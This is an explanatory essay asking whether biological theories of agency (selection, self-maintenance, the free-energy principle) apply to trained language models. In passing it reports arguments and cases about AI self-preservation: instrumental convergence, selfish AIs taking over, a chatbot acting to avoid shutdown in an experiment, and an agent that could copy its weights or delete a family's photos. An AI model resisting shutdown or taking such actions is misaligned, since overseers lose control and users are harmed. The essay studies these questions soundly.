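# Whether theories of evolved agency apply to trained neural networks

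## What theories of evolved agency say, and how a neural network is trained

Agency is the capacity to act toward goals. A bacterium swims toward sugar, and a swallow flies south in autumn. Biologists explain such behaviour by the fact that organisms descend from ancestors that outbred their rivals and must keep rebuilding their own bodies to stay alive. Artificial neural networks, the technology behind chatbots and most other current AI, now carry out long tasks in a way that also looks purposeful. Researchers disagree about whether the explanations of evolved agency, meaning agency in organisms, help in understanding these networks.

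Theorists disagree most sharply about survival. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American in 2019, in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich take a similar view in *The Selfish Machine?*, but add that selfish AI systems could well take over if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among developers may let natural selection act on AI systems anyway. In April 2026, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary announced a paper in which biologists and AI researchers say that AI able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge.

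Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, reaches the same worry without appealing to evolution. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve whatever goals people gave it. The general thesis that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate ones is called instrumental convergence. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, interviewed for the same article, thinks a machine would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, one that maintains itself and can fail.

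This disagreement is partly about AI, but a good deal of it is about organisms. Zador and LeCun trace the will to live to natural selection, while Di Paolo traces it to self-maintenance, so they look for different things in a machine.

### Where an organism's goals come from

On the selection account, an organism's goals are the ends that its traits evolved to serve. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, examines biologists' habit of explaining evolved behaviour as if the animal had reasons. For example, a biologist may say that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. The biologist need not believe that the rat thinks this, because the explanation is shorthand for why the behaviour evolved. Okasha defends this shorthand on the condition that the animal has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits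 evolved because they contributed to a single end, its fitness, or expected success at leaving descendants. Sometimes the condition fails. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. This behaviour serves the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, so a biologist who treats the ant as one agent with one goal will misread it.

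Okasha's earlier book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), also limits what one may treat as an agent. Wilson explains in a review of the book that Okasha accepts describing a cactus as an agent whose spines are a strategy against browsing animals, because the cactus is a product of selection. But describing natural selection itself as an agent with aims often leads to confusion.

Selection needs very little to get going. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced it to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary:

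1. Individuals in a population vary.
2. The variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce.
3. Offspring inherit those differences from their parents, at least in part.

Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates in more broth than they can use. Suppose they start in equal numbers, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After five hours, the fast strain has multiplied 32,768 times and the slow one 1,024 times, so the fast strain makes up 97 per cent of the flask, though no bacteria had to compete for food. Lewontin's conditions include nothing about genes or bodies, so it is sensible to ask whether neural networks meet them. They also include nothing about goals. The fast strain became common just by dividing quickly, and it takes a further argument to show that selection in a particular setting will produce anything that looks after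 itself.

Self-maintenance theorists start with the organism as it is now, whatever its ancestry. A cell's chemistry builds the membrane that holds the chemistry together. They call this organizational closure, meaning that the parts produce and repair the parts they depend on. Such a system has something at stake, because food is good for it and poison is bad for it without an outside observer or designer deciding so. Virenque and Mossio (2023), in *What is Agency?*, present this view as autonomy theory. In a survey of the field, *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, the science writer Ball (2023) notes that theorists often take an agent's ultimate goal to be keeping itself going, and that on this view a robot has only "pseudo-agency", since its designer supplied the goal.

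The selection account and the self-maintenance account make the same predictions for most animals, because an animal that fails to maintain itself for long leaves few offspring. The accounts diverge for *Antechinus*, a genus of small Australian marsupials whose males mate so frantically in their one breeding season that they die soon after it. If this behavior leaves more offspring, selection fully explains it, but it is an awkward case for the view that all goals stem from self-maintenance. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) criticizes the self-maintenance tradition on different grounds, arguing that it risks treating agency as something that comes with life, without explaining how agency could have emerged gradually from simpler matter.

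A much wider account makes agency a physical property of whatever persists. Its best-known source is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. Roughly, anything that lasts has to keep returning to a limited range of states, and it can be described as if it had a statistical boundary (a "Markov blanket") between its inside and its surroundings, predicted what will happen to it, and acted to keep its prediction errors small. A neural network would easily count as an agent on this account. But pendulums, power grids and candles may also fit such a description, as López-Díaz and Gershenson point out, and nobody expects a candle to resist being blown out.

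### How a language model is made and used

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. In each layer, a computer multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the results to the next layer. In a large language model, the numbers entering the first layer represent text, and the final outputs are probabilities, one for each word or fragment of a word (a "token") that might come next. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Engineers start with random weights and let an optimisation algorithm change them, rather than choosing the values themselves. A "trained network" is one whose weights were produced in this way.

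Most of the changing happens in pretraining. The algorithm takes a passage from an enormous collection of text, runs the network on it, and computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Calculus then yields, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly, and the algorithm moves each weight a short way downhill:

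new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

This is gradient descent. After many rounds of it, over trillions of tokens, the network continues almost any text fluently.

To turn a model that continues text into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several attempts at a task, a program or another network scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make output like the high-scoring attempts more probable. For a programming task, the score may record only whether the code passes its tests. The quantity that the algorithm improves, loss or score, is called the training objective. It can differ from the network's learned goal, which is what the finished network tends to bring about. Throughout training, the algorithm normally edits a single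 set of weights in place.

When training ends, the company copies the file of weights to many machines, and each copy serves many users. In ordinary use the weights do not change. The text of a conversation sits in temporary memory, where it affects the next token, and the model retains nothing of it afterwards unless other software saves notes. Companies usually build the "agents" they sell by running a model of this kind in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program executes it, and the result comes back as more text to continue.

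So a chatbot's output does nothing to keep the chatbot in existence. "What it says has no bearing on what it is", according to the Quanta Magazine article on scary stories. That is true of ordinary chat, with some exceptions. Developers can train a later version on saved conversations, and an agent with access to the right servers could copy or delete the file.

After some months the company releases a new version, which its engineers have trained from scratch or by continuing from the old weights. The company eventually stops running the old version but may keep the file in storage. People make these decisions, and may continue to do so for a while even if AI systems take over more of the design work. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that build their own successors, and in its model humans still choose which lineages get computing power.

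### When a conclusion about organisms transfers

Even if animals want to live because they evolved, it does not follow from this alone that AI systems, which did not evolve, do not want to live, because the drive might have other sources. Nor does it follow that a machine has an animal's motives because it behaves like one.

To test whether a conclusion about organisms also applies to trained networks, one identifies the premise it depends on and checks whether that premise is true of the networks. Even if it is false, the conclusion applies when another premise that is true of the networks leads to the same conclusion.

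An animal with low energy reserves stops what it is doing and looks for food. On the selection account, its ancestors varied in how promptly they foraged when their reserves ran low. The prompt ones starved less often and left more young, which inherited the promptness. A cleaning robot with a low battery also stops what it is doing and drives to its charger. The robot has no ancestors in the relevant sense, so the account's premise fails, but the behaviour could have another origin. An engineer may have written a rule that sends the robot to its dock at 15 per cent charge. Or an algorithm may have trained the robot's controller to maximise the floor area it cleans in a week, and a robot with a dead battery cleans nothing. In either case the robot will seek energy when it runs low, so at least that conclusion applies to it as well as to the animal.

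Stronger conclusions about hunger do not carry over to the robot. A starving animal will take risks and fight for food, but if somebody unplugs the dock, the robot with the written rule still drives there and sits until its battery runs out. The trained controller is more flexible, but only in ways that raised its score. If the score had rewarded an empty battery at the end of each day, the same algorithm would have produced a robot that drains its own battery. A flat battery also differs from death, because anyone can recharge it. A self-maintenance theorist would say that the selection account missed the important premise from the start, which is that eating rebuilds the animal's body, while charging does not rebuild any part of the robot. Whether conclusions about hunger apply to the robot therefore depends on which theory of hunger one uses, as well as on how the robot works.

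### Whether biology needs the concept at all

Biologists have not settled what theory of agency there is to apply to neural networks. In 2025 the philosopher James DiFrisco and his colleague Richard Gawne published *Biological agency*, subtitled "a concept without a research program". They argue against the claim that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed self-determination that neither physiology nor natural selection explains. They think selection explains why organisms seem to pursue goals and mechanisms explain how, which leaves nothing more to explain. They also object that if a biologist infers a goal from what an organism did, and then cites that goal to explain what it did, the explanation is circular.

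Ball's *A response to 'Biological agency'* argues that DiFrisco and Gawne's critique rests on a category error, because agency is a phenomenon to explain, not a rival to explanation by selection. Chemists can list the molecular steps of photosynthesis and still have a use for the word. Ball's own example is hunger. Hunger is adaptive, but knowing this leaves open how the brain represents hunger and what an animal does about it. A hungry fox may chase a hare or decide that the chase is not worth the effort, and a biologist can call either response adaptive after the fact. Ball grants that some enthusiasts for agency have made the claims that DiFrisco and Gawne attack, and that the question about evidence is a good one. Ball answers it by pointing to the decision-making circuits in the fox's brain, which researchers can study whether or not the fox catches the hare.

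Both sides hold that evolution produced goal-directed behaviour and that ordinary mechanisms carry it out. They disagree about whether a fox and a bacterium share some general property that deserves its own theory, and so far nobody has a good theory of it. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Okasha remarks that "agency" often seems to be a fancy synonym for flexible behaviour, and the researcher Henry Potter says that the way forward is to develop empirical indicators for the different dimensions of agency.

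If DiFrisco and Gawne are right, biology offers the study of AI two questions: what process shaped this system, and how does it work? If Ball is right, there may one day also be a list of ingredients to look for, which Ball hopes would show what a machine needs for agency of its own. The worry about circularity applies to networks under either view. When a chatbot in an experiment acts to avoid a shutdown, saying that it has a survival goal explains nothing without evidence that connects the goal to more than that one act. The evidence might come from the model's behaviour in many other settings or from the inside of the network. Researchers who look inside a network have an advantage over people who study animals, because they can read every weight and change any of them.

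## Self-maintenance as the source of an organism's goals

Self-maintenance theorists accept that behaviour alone is weak evidence that a system has goals of its own. They prefer to ask how the system keeps itself going, and they usually start with a single cell. Their argument runs like this:

1. A cell uses nutrients to build enzymes, which speed up its chemical reactions, and a membrane, which holds the reacting molecules together. The reactions that build these parts would stop without them.
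2. The parts wear out, so a cell that stops rebuilding itself falls apart.
3. Whether the cell can go on rebuilding itself depends on its surroundings. Sugar gives it energy and material, while some poisons break down its membrane.
4. Sugar is therefore good for the cell and poison is bad for it.
5. So the cell's own existence sets a standard that its activity can meet or miss.

Step 1 describes organizational closure, and step 2 describes what theorists call precariousness. The standard in step 5 is an intrinsic norm because no user or designer supplied it. A clock can also go wrong, but only by the standard of people who want to know the time. A planet cannot go wrong, since it follows the laws of motion whatever path it takes.

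Nobody disputes the chemistry in the first three steps. Step 4 is hard to justify because it moves from a claim about what keeps a cell going to a claim about what is good for the cell.

### From self-production to norms

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this kind of organisation in the early 1970s to say what distinguishes living things from everything else. They named it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components and a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces the later connection with goals to a 2002 paper by Varela and Andreas Weber, who were inspired by the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas had argued that an organism, unlike inert matter, exists only by continually doing something, which makes existing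 its goal. Barrett also finds a troublesome ambiguity in how theorists of this school define values and norms.

A candle flame goes out without oxygen, much as an animal dies without it, yet few people would say that oxygen is good for the flame. The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio deal with such cases by defining closure more exactly, as a closure of constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being changed by it. An enzyme, for example, steers one reaction after another, although it eventually degrades and the cell has to replace it. A cell's constraints jointly direct the processes that replace them, whereas a candle's wick channels melted wax to the flame, but the flame never makes a wick. Matter and energy pass through both the cell and the candle, so they differ only in where their constraints come from. The philosopher Justin Garson objects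 that closure of constraints may also fit many simple systems that nobody considers alive. If Garson is right, either those systems also have norms or closure is not enough to create norms.

### Three conditions for agency

A thing can have needs without acting to meet them. A kitten needs warmth, but its mother can warm it by curling up around it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), use cases like this to arrive at three conditions for agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They consider each condition necessary and the three together sufficient.

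An individual, in this sense, is a system that marks itself off from its surroundings. An observer can treat a desk, a lamp and a pen as one system, a workplace, but only for the observer's convenience. If a robot is one thing only because its designer finds it useful to treat it as one, then its identity depends on the designer's, and what makes the designer one thing must also be explained. A cell avoids this regress because it produces its own boundary.

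Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues consider defining this by who supplies the energy, and reject the idea because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and still goes where it wants. Statistical measures of influence do not work well either, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move through the air in almost the same way. The authors settle on a weaker notion, modulation. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the conditions under which the two affect each other:

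rate of change of S = F(S, E), given Q

rate of change of E = G(S, E), given Q

These equations treat agent and environment alike. The asymmetry enters through a third equation, which holds only at certain times and in which p stands for some of the conditions in Q:

change in p = H(S)

The diver's muscles change p from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls the diver down. When somebody slips, the environment changes p.

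Normativity means that the modulation serves a norm the system itself generates. A Parkinson's tremor starts in the person's own body but serves none of their goals, so it is not an action.

A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets all three conditions, because the swimming feeds the metabolism that drives it. Other systems do less well:

| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
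|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | In part: its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it makes neither wick nor candle | No: it burns in the same way until the wax runs out | Doubtful: it can go out, but it does nothing that could count as a mistake |
| Thermostat | No: people build it and repair it | In part: it switches the heating on and off | No: the householder chooses the temperature |
| Bacterium | Yes: it builds its own membrane and enzymes | Yes: it steers by changing how its flagella, or tails, rotate | Yes: it needs the sugar to keep going |
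| Deployed language model | No: it neither makes nor repairs its weights or its hardware | In part: it responds to prompts, but in a loop it can prompt itself | No: developers choose the training objective |

A flame can go out, but it can do nothing to prevent this. A thermostat does respond to cold, but it would not be harmed if the house froze. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that accounts like that of Barandiaran and colleagues are too permissive, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats all show stable or recurrent behaviour. This criticism seems too harsh, because Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition also requires that the norm come from the system itself, and a thermostat's norm plainly does not.

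The three conditions don't mention carbon or cells. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is enough for agency when an organism has to regulate its interactions, but that it may not be necessary. They allow for other self-sustaining networks, such as a set of habits that survives because each habit leads to behaviour that reinforces the others. Software could therefore qualify. An AI agent that writes notes to itself and later acts on them has at least a faint version of such a loop.

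### How language models fare

Barandiaran later applied the conditions to chatbots with the philosopher Lola Almendros in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They conclude that language models fail on individuality and normativity and partly fail on interactional asymmetry. On individuality, they point out that a model does not produce itself and that its activity does not even directly affect it. They also find it hard to say whether the agent would be the text passing through the network, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware, which is indifferent to what it computes.

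As for norms, the developers supply the loss function, and nothing the model does puts it in danger. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model often fails to notice its own mistake until somebody asks it to check, which they take as a sign that it has no norms of its own. This is the weakest part of their case. They report that developers now build planning and self-checking into "reasoning" models. Such training can teach a model to catch its errors even though they still don't endanger it, so whether a model notices its errors is weak evidence about whether it has intrinsic norms.

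Barandiaran and Almendros judge models more favorably on asymmetry. They compare a model answering a prompt to something rolling downhill, except that the model's output partly reshapes the slope as it goes. Tools and stored notes strengthen this effect. When an agent opens a web page, it changes what text it receives next, which looks much like a change in p.

"Transforming Agency" calls a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. In the paper's terms, an automaton performs operations, an agent performs actions, and either can carry out a "task". People with purposes wrote the text a model is trained on, so the model's output often has the structure of purposeful work even though, on this view, the model has no purpose.

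Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, goes much further, and proposes that people stop using the term "AI agent" altogether. Jaeger separates organisms from algorithms by three differences:

- Organisms manufacture themselves, which gives them the goal of staying alive. An algorithm's goals come from the people who wrote it or chose its data.
- In an organism, the symbolic and physical sides are inseparable. A cell's genes, for example, help to build the machinery that reads them. Engineers design computers to keep software and hardware as separate as possible.
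- Organisms live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading. An algorithm lives in a small world, in which its instructions and formatted data define every problem.

Jaeger infers from these differences that general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from current AI research, and predicts that if anyone ever creates it, they will do so in a biological laboratory. This conclusion depends largely on Jaeger's definition of general intelligence, which lists seven marks, including the ability to set one's own goals. Jaeger holds that algorithms can handle only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. By that definition, a system that solved every problem anyone gave it would still lack general intelligence if people had supplied its goals. Jaeger also grants that algorithms may outperform people at particular tasks, so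 the claim about goals doesn't limit how well an algorithm can pursue the goals it has.

### Four properties instead of one

The framework of López-Díaz and Gershenson is more useful for comparing machines, because it separates properties that other accounts run together:

- Autonomy: the system regenerates the constraints on which it depends, while matter and energy flow through it.
- Goal-directedness: the system tends toward conditions in which it can continue to exist, and recovers them after a disturbance.
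- Agency: the system chooses among possible interactions in the light of what may happen later, and it produced the internal organisation that lets it do so.
- Open-endedness: the system can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

Agency in this sense requires more than the capacity to act toward goals. A thermostat doesn't qualify because engineers fixed what it measures, what it controls and which temperature counts as correct. Systems can also have some of these properties, or related ones such as reproduction, without the rest. Chemists have made tiny polymer bubbles that grow and multiply, and López-Díaz and Gershenson use them almost as a negative control, on the grounds that any test that rates the bubbles as strongly agentive must be too lax.

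They also propose ways to measure these properties. One, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns a system's "interpreters", meaning whatever connects a signal to its consequences. In a bacterium, the receptor that detects sugar and so alters the swimming is an interpreter. Each interpreter gets a weight according to how much the system's survival depends on it, and then

index = weight of the working interpreters that the system itself produces ÷ weight of all its interpreters

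A cell that made three of its four equally important interpreters would score 0.75. For a language-model agent, the interpreters would include the program that cuts text into tokens, the model's weights, and the software that executes commands. Since engineers supply all of these, the index should be close to zero, though an agent that wrote and maintained some of its own tools might score a little higher. But the weights in the formula depend on survival, and it is unclear what survival means for a language model, so an experimenter would have to settle that before measuring anything. So far the index is a proposal without supporting measurements.

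According to López-Díaz and Gershenson, present AI systems lack closure, survival conditions of their own, and interpreters they produced themselves. They argue that more computation would not help, because the machine would have to take part in making and repairing the structures that guide its computing. But they think closure does not depend on a particular material, and they would accept a synthetic, non-living system as an agent if it met these requirements. They see the obstacle as one of design, while Jaeger thinks no purely algorithmic system can overcome it, even inside a robot.

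### Could a machine maintain itself?

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel answers people who argue that AI could not be conscious because it is not autopoietic. He thinks familiar engineering might be enough to make an AI autopoietic, and describes a robot that would be. The robot runs on solar power and moves toward light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault in its left leg, it orders a new part, checks that the delivery is compatible, and replaces the damaged piece. It has three processors, and can eject a bad one and run on the other two until a new one arrives. Sensors inside its shell detect light coming through cracks.

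Schwitzgebel considers several objections. The robot depends on deliveries, but people depend on vitamins and amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and sometimes order them online. The robot replaces parts only occasionally, while a body renews itself continually, but one could put the robot in an acidic environment where it had to keep coating its shell with fresh lacquer. The robot does not reproduce, but Maturana and Varela did not require that. They also wrote that a system's organisation "does not specify the properties of the components which realize the machine". Schwitzgebel infers that they might have accepted an autopoietic machine built of ordinary electronics.

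Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, agree that autopoietic theory defines life by organisation and not by any special ingredient, but they deny that any material will do. On their reading, an autopoietic system must be unstable by nature, and its components must transform and produce one another as molecules do. Most of the robot's parts, by contrast, would last for years in storage. The comparison with vitamins is also imperfect, because a person who eats an amino acid builds it into a protein, while the robot receives a finished leg. Schwitzgebel anticipates this objection and has the leg arrive in three pieces, which the robot joins. That partly answers it, but a factory still does nearly all of the making.

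*Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) distinguishes three meanings of "metabolism" that help clarify how much of itself a system must make to have a stake. In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it needs energy to exist, as any running computer program does. In a stronger sense, it must collect or receive its own supply of energy and use it for its activities. The neurologist Grey Walter's robot "tortoises" did this around 1950, stopping what they were doing to recharge their batteries. Biologists mean something stronger still, the use of energy and matter to build and maintain the body itself. A language model in a data centre metabolises only in the weakest sense. Schwitzgebel's robot falls somewhere between the tortoises and a bacterium, and the argument about norms does not establish exactly where a stake begins.

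A stricter objection applies to software. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that a physical process counts as a computation only relative to someone's choices about which physical states stand for which symbols and where the system's boundaries lie. They conclude that running a program cannot by itself give anything intrinsic significance. They are writing about consciousness, and they leave open that an artificial system with the right physical processes could be conscious. The objection is weaker against the robot, which would physically collapse without power however anyone described its computations.

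Present language models do not maintain themselves. In a data centre, technicians replace failed drives and processors, a utility supplies the electricity, and a company pays for both. The model may help indirectly, since its answers attract the customers whose money pays the technicians. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about a desktop computer, which sometimes prompts its owner to install new parts. But in ordinary use the model does not adjust its answers to the state of the hardware, and it would give the same ones if the company were about to go bankrupt. Needing help does not rule out self-maintenance, because the kitten needs help too. But the kitten's own cells rebuild its body while its mother warms it, so the warmth is at least good for the kitten, whereas the file that holds the model's weights does not rebuild itself.

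The self-maintaining agent may be a larger system that includes the model. *I Act Therefore I Live?* argues that groups, and systems made up of people and machines, can meet the three conditions, though only because of their living members. An AI company, with its staff and servers, might then be an agent that maintains itself. The model would be one of its parts, and the company would be what has a stake in continuing to exist.

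Software that paid its own bills would be a harder case. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) measures an autonomous agent on a public blockchain against the same conditions, but covers normativity only through an economic precondition, a quantity that has to stay above zero. An agent that had to earn enough to rent its servers, and stopped running when its money was gone, could fail by its own conduct and could act to prevent this, which comes close to precariousness. People would still build and repair the servers, so a strict theorist like Jaeger would be unpersuaded. But a theorist who accepted Schwitzgebel's robot would have trouble explaining why renting a working computer is so different from ordering a new leg.

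### What follows if a network has nothing at stake

Even if the self-maintenance theorists are right that a language model has no stake in anything, including its own survival, it does not follow that the model will not pursue goals competently or in harmful ways. That conclusion assumes that only a system with something to lose can pursue a goal well. Chess programs refute this as a general claim, because they have nothing to lose and the best ones beat every human player.

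Froese and Di Paolo distinguish behavioural autonomy, the usual sense of the term in robotics, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns whether a system makes and maintains itself. An AI agent that works on a program overnight without supervision has behavioural autonomy, whether or not it has any constitutive autonomy.

Harm does not require self-maintenance either. López-Díaz and Gershenson say a virus is not autonomous because it cannot regenerate what it needs to continue, but they add that within a host it takes part in processes with large effects. A virus has no metabolism of its own to protect, yet it can kill people. Natural selection made viruses effective, so they don't show where a network's competence might come from. An example without evolution would be an AI agent whose owner tells it to free up disk space, and which deletes the only copies of the family's photographs. It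 could do this without having any interest in the outcome.

A defender of the inference could make the weaker claim that a system with nothing at stake can be competent only in small worlds such as chess. In a large world, what matters is not specified in advance, and an organism uses its needs to tell what is relevant. This is the most interesting form of the argument because it predicts that a system without needs will perform poorly once problems stop being well defined.

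So far the prediction has done badly. Jaeger listed common sense among the things algorithms cannot handle, but Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models have passed several tests designed to require it, including the Winograd schemas. In a typical schema, the test-taker reads that a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and has to say which object "it" refers to. Jaeger could object that a test with an answer key is a small world. Long practical tasks are better evidence, and when Barandiaran and Almendros wrote, AI agents still did far worse than people on them. They attributed this to accumulating errors. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time and any failure ruins the task, a task of 50 steps succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. But engineers can improve those odds with more accurate models and better checking, neither of which gives the model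 a stake. Agents can now complete long programming projects, including many with vague instructions.

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, but they warn against finding this reassuring. In their view, the common account of these models as simple statistical processors, dangerous mostly because people overestimate them, overlooks what the models can do, including the risks.

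If a model has no stake in its own continued existence, self-maintenance cannot explain why it would resist being switched off. Any resistance must have another explanation, perhaps its training or a goal it can achieve only while running.

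## The free-energy principle applied to organisms and to networks

Self-maintenance theorists exclude language models because these models do not build or repair their own parts. The free-energy principle does not require a system to do this. Karl Friston developed the principle in the 2000s as a theory of the brain and later extended it to all living things. It uses the mathematics of prediction to describe anything that persists, and developers train language models to predict, so researchers have found it easy to apply the principle to these models too.

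### Surprise and free energy

"Surprise" here means the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to an observation. A language model's loss has the same formula, but surprise applies to any kind of observation and any model that gives it a probability.

An animal would have trouble computing this number. Suppose its model describes how hidden states of the world, z, give rise to observations, x. To get the probability of x, the animal would have to add up the contributions of every state the world might be in, and there are far too many. Variational free energy, F, avoids that sum. Let q be the animal's belief, which gives each hidden state a probability, and let p(x, z) be the probability that the model gives to a state and an observation together. Then

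F = average over q of [log q(z) − log p(x, z)]

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, rearranges this as

F = KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) − log p(x)

The KL divergence measures how far the animal's belief is from the belief that Bayes's rule would give after x. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The rest of the formula is the surprise, so F is never smaller than the surprise, and keeping F low also keeps surprise low.

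An animal can lower F in two ways. It can change its belief to shrink the divergence, but this does not change the surprise, because it has already observed x. It can lower the surprise only by acting so that it observes something more probable under its model. Friston and other theorists call this combination of perception and action active inference.

Suppose a lizard's model has it in the sun 90 per cent of the time, with its skin feeling warm 95 per cent of the time in the sun and cool 95 per cent of the time in the shade. Its skin now feels cool. Under the model, this had a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, so the surprise is 1.97. If the lizard remains 90 per cent sure that it is in the sun, the divergence raises F to 2.70. Bayes's rule gives a 68 per cent chance of shade, and when the lizard adopts that belief, F drops to 1.97. No further change of belief can lower F,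 but the lizard can crawl into the sun. Its skin then feels warm, which had a probability of 0.86, and F can fall to 0.15.

This works only because the model's 90 per cent stays fixed. If the lizard learned to expect shade after a cloudy month, feeling cool would no longer surprise it and it would have no reason to move. An animal that cared only about avoiding surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Theorists answer this "dark-room" objection by giving the agent a separate probability distribution for the observations it prefers, and by adding a bonus for actions that it expects to be informative. The resulting score for a course of action is its expected free energy. Levine describes a goal as "a prediction the agent works to make true" and gives the example of a creature that prefers a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is improbable under its preferences, so it puts on a coat.

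But the answer to the dark-room objection makes the theory much less specific. Levine points out that any bounded scale of preferences over observations can be turned into such a distribution. Active inference can therefore describe an agent that wants to be warm or one that wants to freeze, and it does not predict which we will find. For animals, evolution can supply that prediction. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) imagine a creature that cannot swim and has never seen a river. Entering the river would resolve its uncertainty about water but also drown it. After a few generations of natural selection, such creatures expect that they do not belong in water, so they stay away from the bank.

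### From lasting to predicting

The lizard had a model, but Friston makes the bolder claim that one can treat anything that lasts as if it had one. His argument relies on the Markov blanket, an idea from statistics. A set of variables forms a Markov blanket around a system if, once you know their values, knowing the inside of the system gives you no further information about the outside. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this independence with a burglar alarm that detects motion. Once you know that something moved, learning that it was a cat does not change your estimate of whether the alarm went off.

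Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For a nervous system these are the states of the sense organs and the muscles. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A thing that lasts stays within a small part of the range of states it could be in. A living fish is nearly always wet.
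2. An observer can write down how probable each state is for a thing of that kind, and treat these probabilities as the thing's own model. Its surprise is then low on average, because it is usually in its usual states.
3. The inside and the outside influence each other through the blanket, so they tend to be correlated. The observer can read the state of the inside as a belief about the outside.
4. Under some further mathematical conditions, the inside and the active states change, on average, in the direction that lowers F.
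5. The thing therefore behaves as if it predicted its inputs and acted to bring them about.

Steps 4 and 5 need the most care. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* examines the conditions behind step 4 for linear systems with weakly coupled parts, which are about the simplest case, and finds that only a very narrow class of them has the required statistical structure. Step 5 is an interpretation, and the mathematics would be the same without it. For example, a fish on a riverbank is in a surprising state in the sense that living fish are seldom there, but whether anything in the fish made a prediction has to be settled by studying fish brains.

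### Prediction without action

A language model makes predictions, and pretraining lowers its average surprise at human text. Levine splits this average into the KL divergence between human writing and the model's imitation of it, and a constant that no model can reduce because people's writing is partly unpredictable. Training reduces the divergence.

This quantity is related to F but not identical to it. The divergence in F compares a belief about hidden states with the ideal belief, whereas the one in pretraining compares two distributions over texts. A language model also gives each next token a probability directly, so engineers can use the surprise itself instead of an upper bound on it.

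A more important difference is that pretraining offers only one of the lizard's two options. The algorithm can change the network's weights, but the network's predictions don't affect the text it sees next. In ordinary use the weights are fixed too, but the model's output becomes part of its input, so it can make its input more predictable. The best way to do so would be to repeat one phrase forever, the equivalent of an organism staying in a dark room. Models do sometimes get stuck in such loops, but developers regard this as a fault and try to remove it.

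Whether a model lasts depends on the standards of the company that keeps it, not directly on how well it predicts. An animal that is badly wrong about rivers may drown, but bad predictions do not damage a file of weights. The company may delete a model that predicts badly, but it could also keep the file for research.

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and colleagues argue that the central difference between generative AI and living things is that generative AI is passive. An animal uses its model to control its body, so the model has to cover the consequences of the animal's own actions, and every action tests the model. They argue that this testing is essential to genuine understanding. *Active inference goes to school* makes a similar contrast, and adds that an animal's engagement with the world becomes meaningful to it partly because the animal keeps bodily quantities near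 their set points.

This is an accurate description of pretraining. The claim about understanding is harder to assess, but part of it concerns knowledge of causes, which we can test. Someone who only watches will learn that smoke and fire occur together. To find out that making smoke does not make fire, somebody has to intervene, for instance by switching on a smoke machine. This seems to favour learners who act, but a language model can also learn from what people who have used smoke machines write about them.

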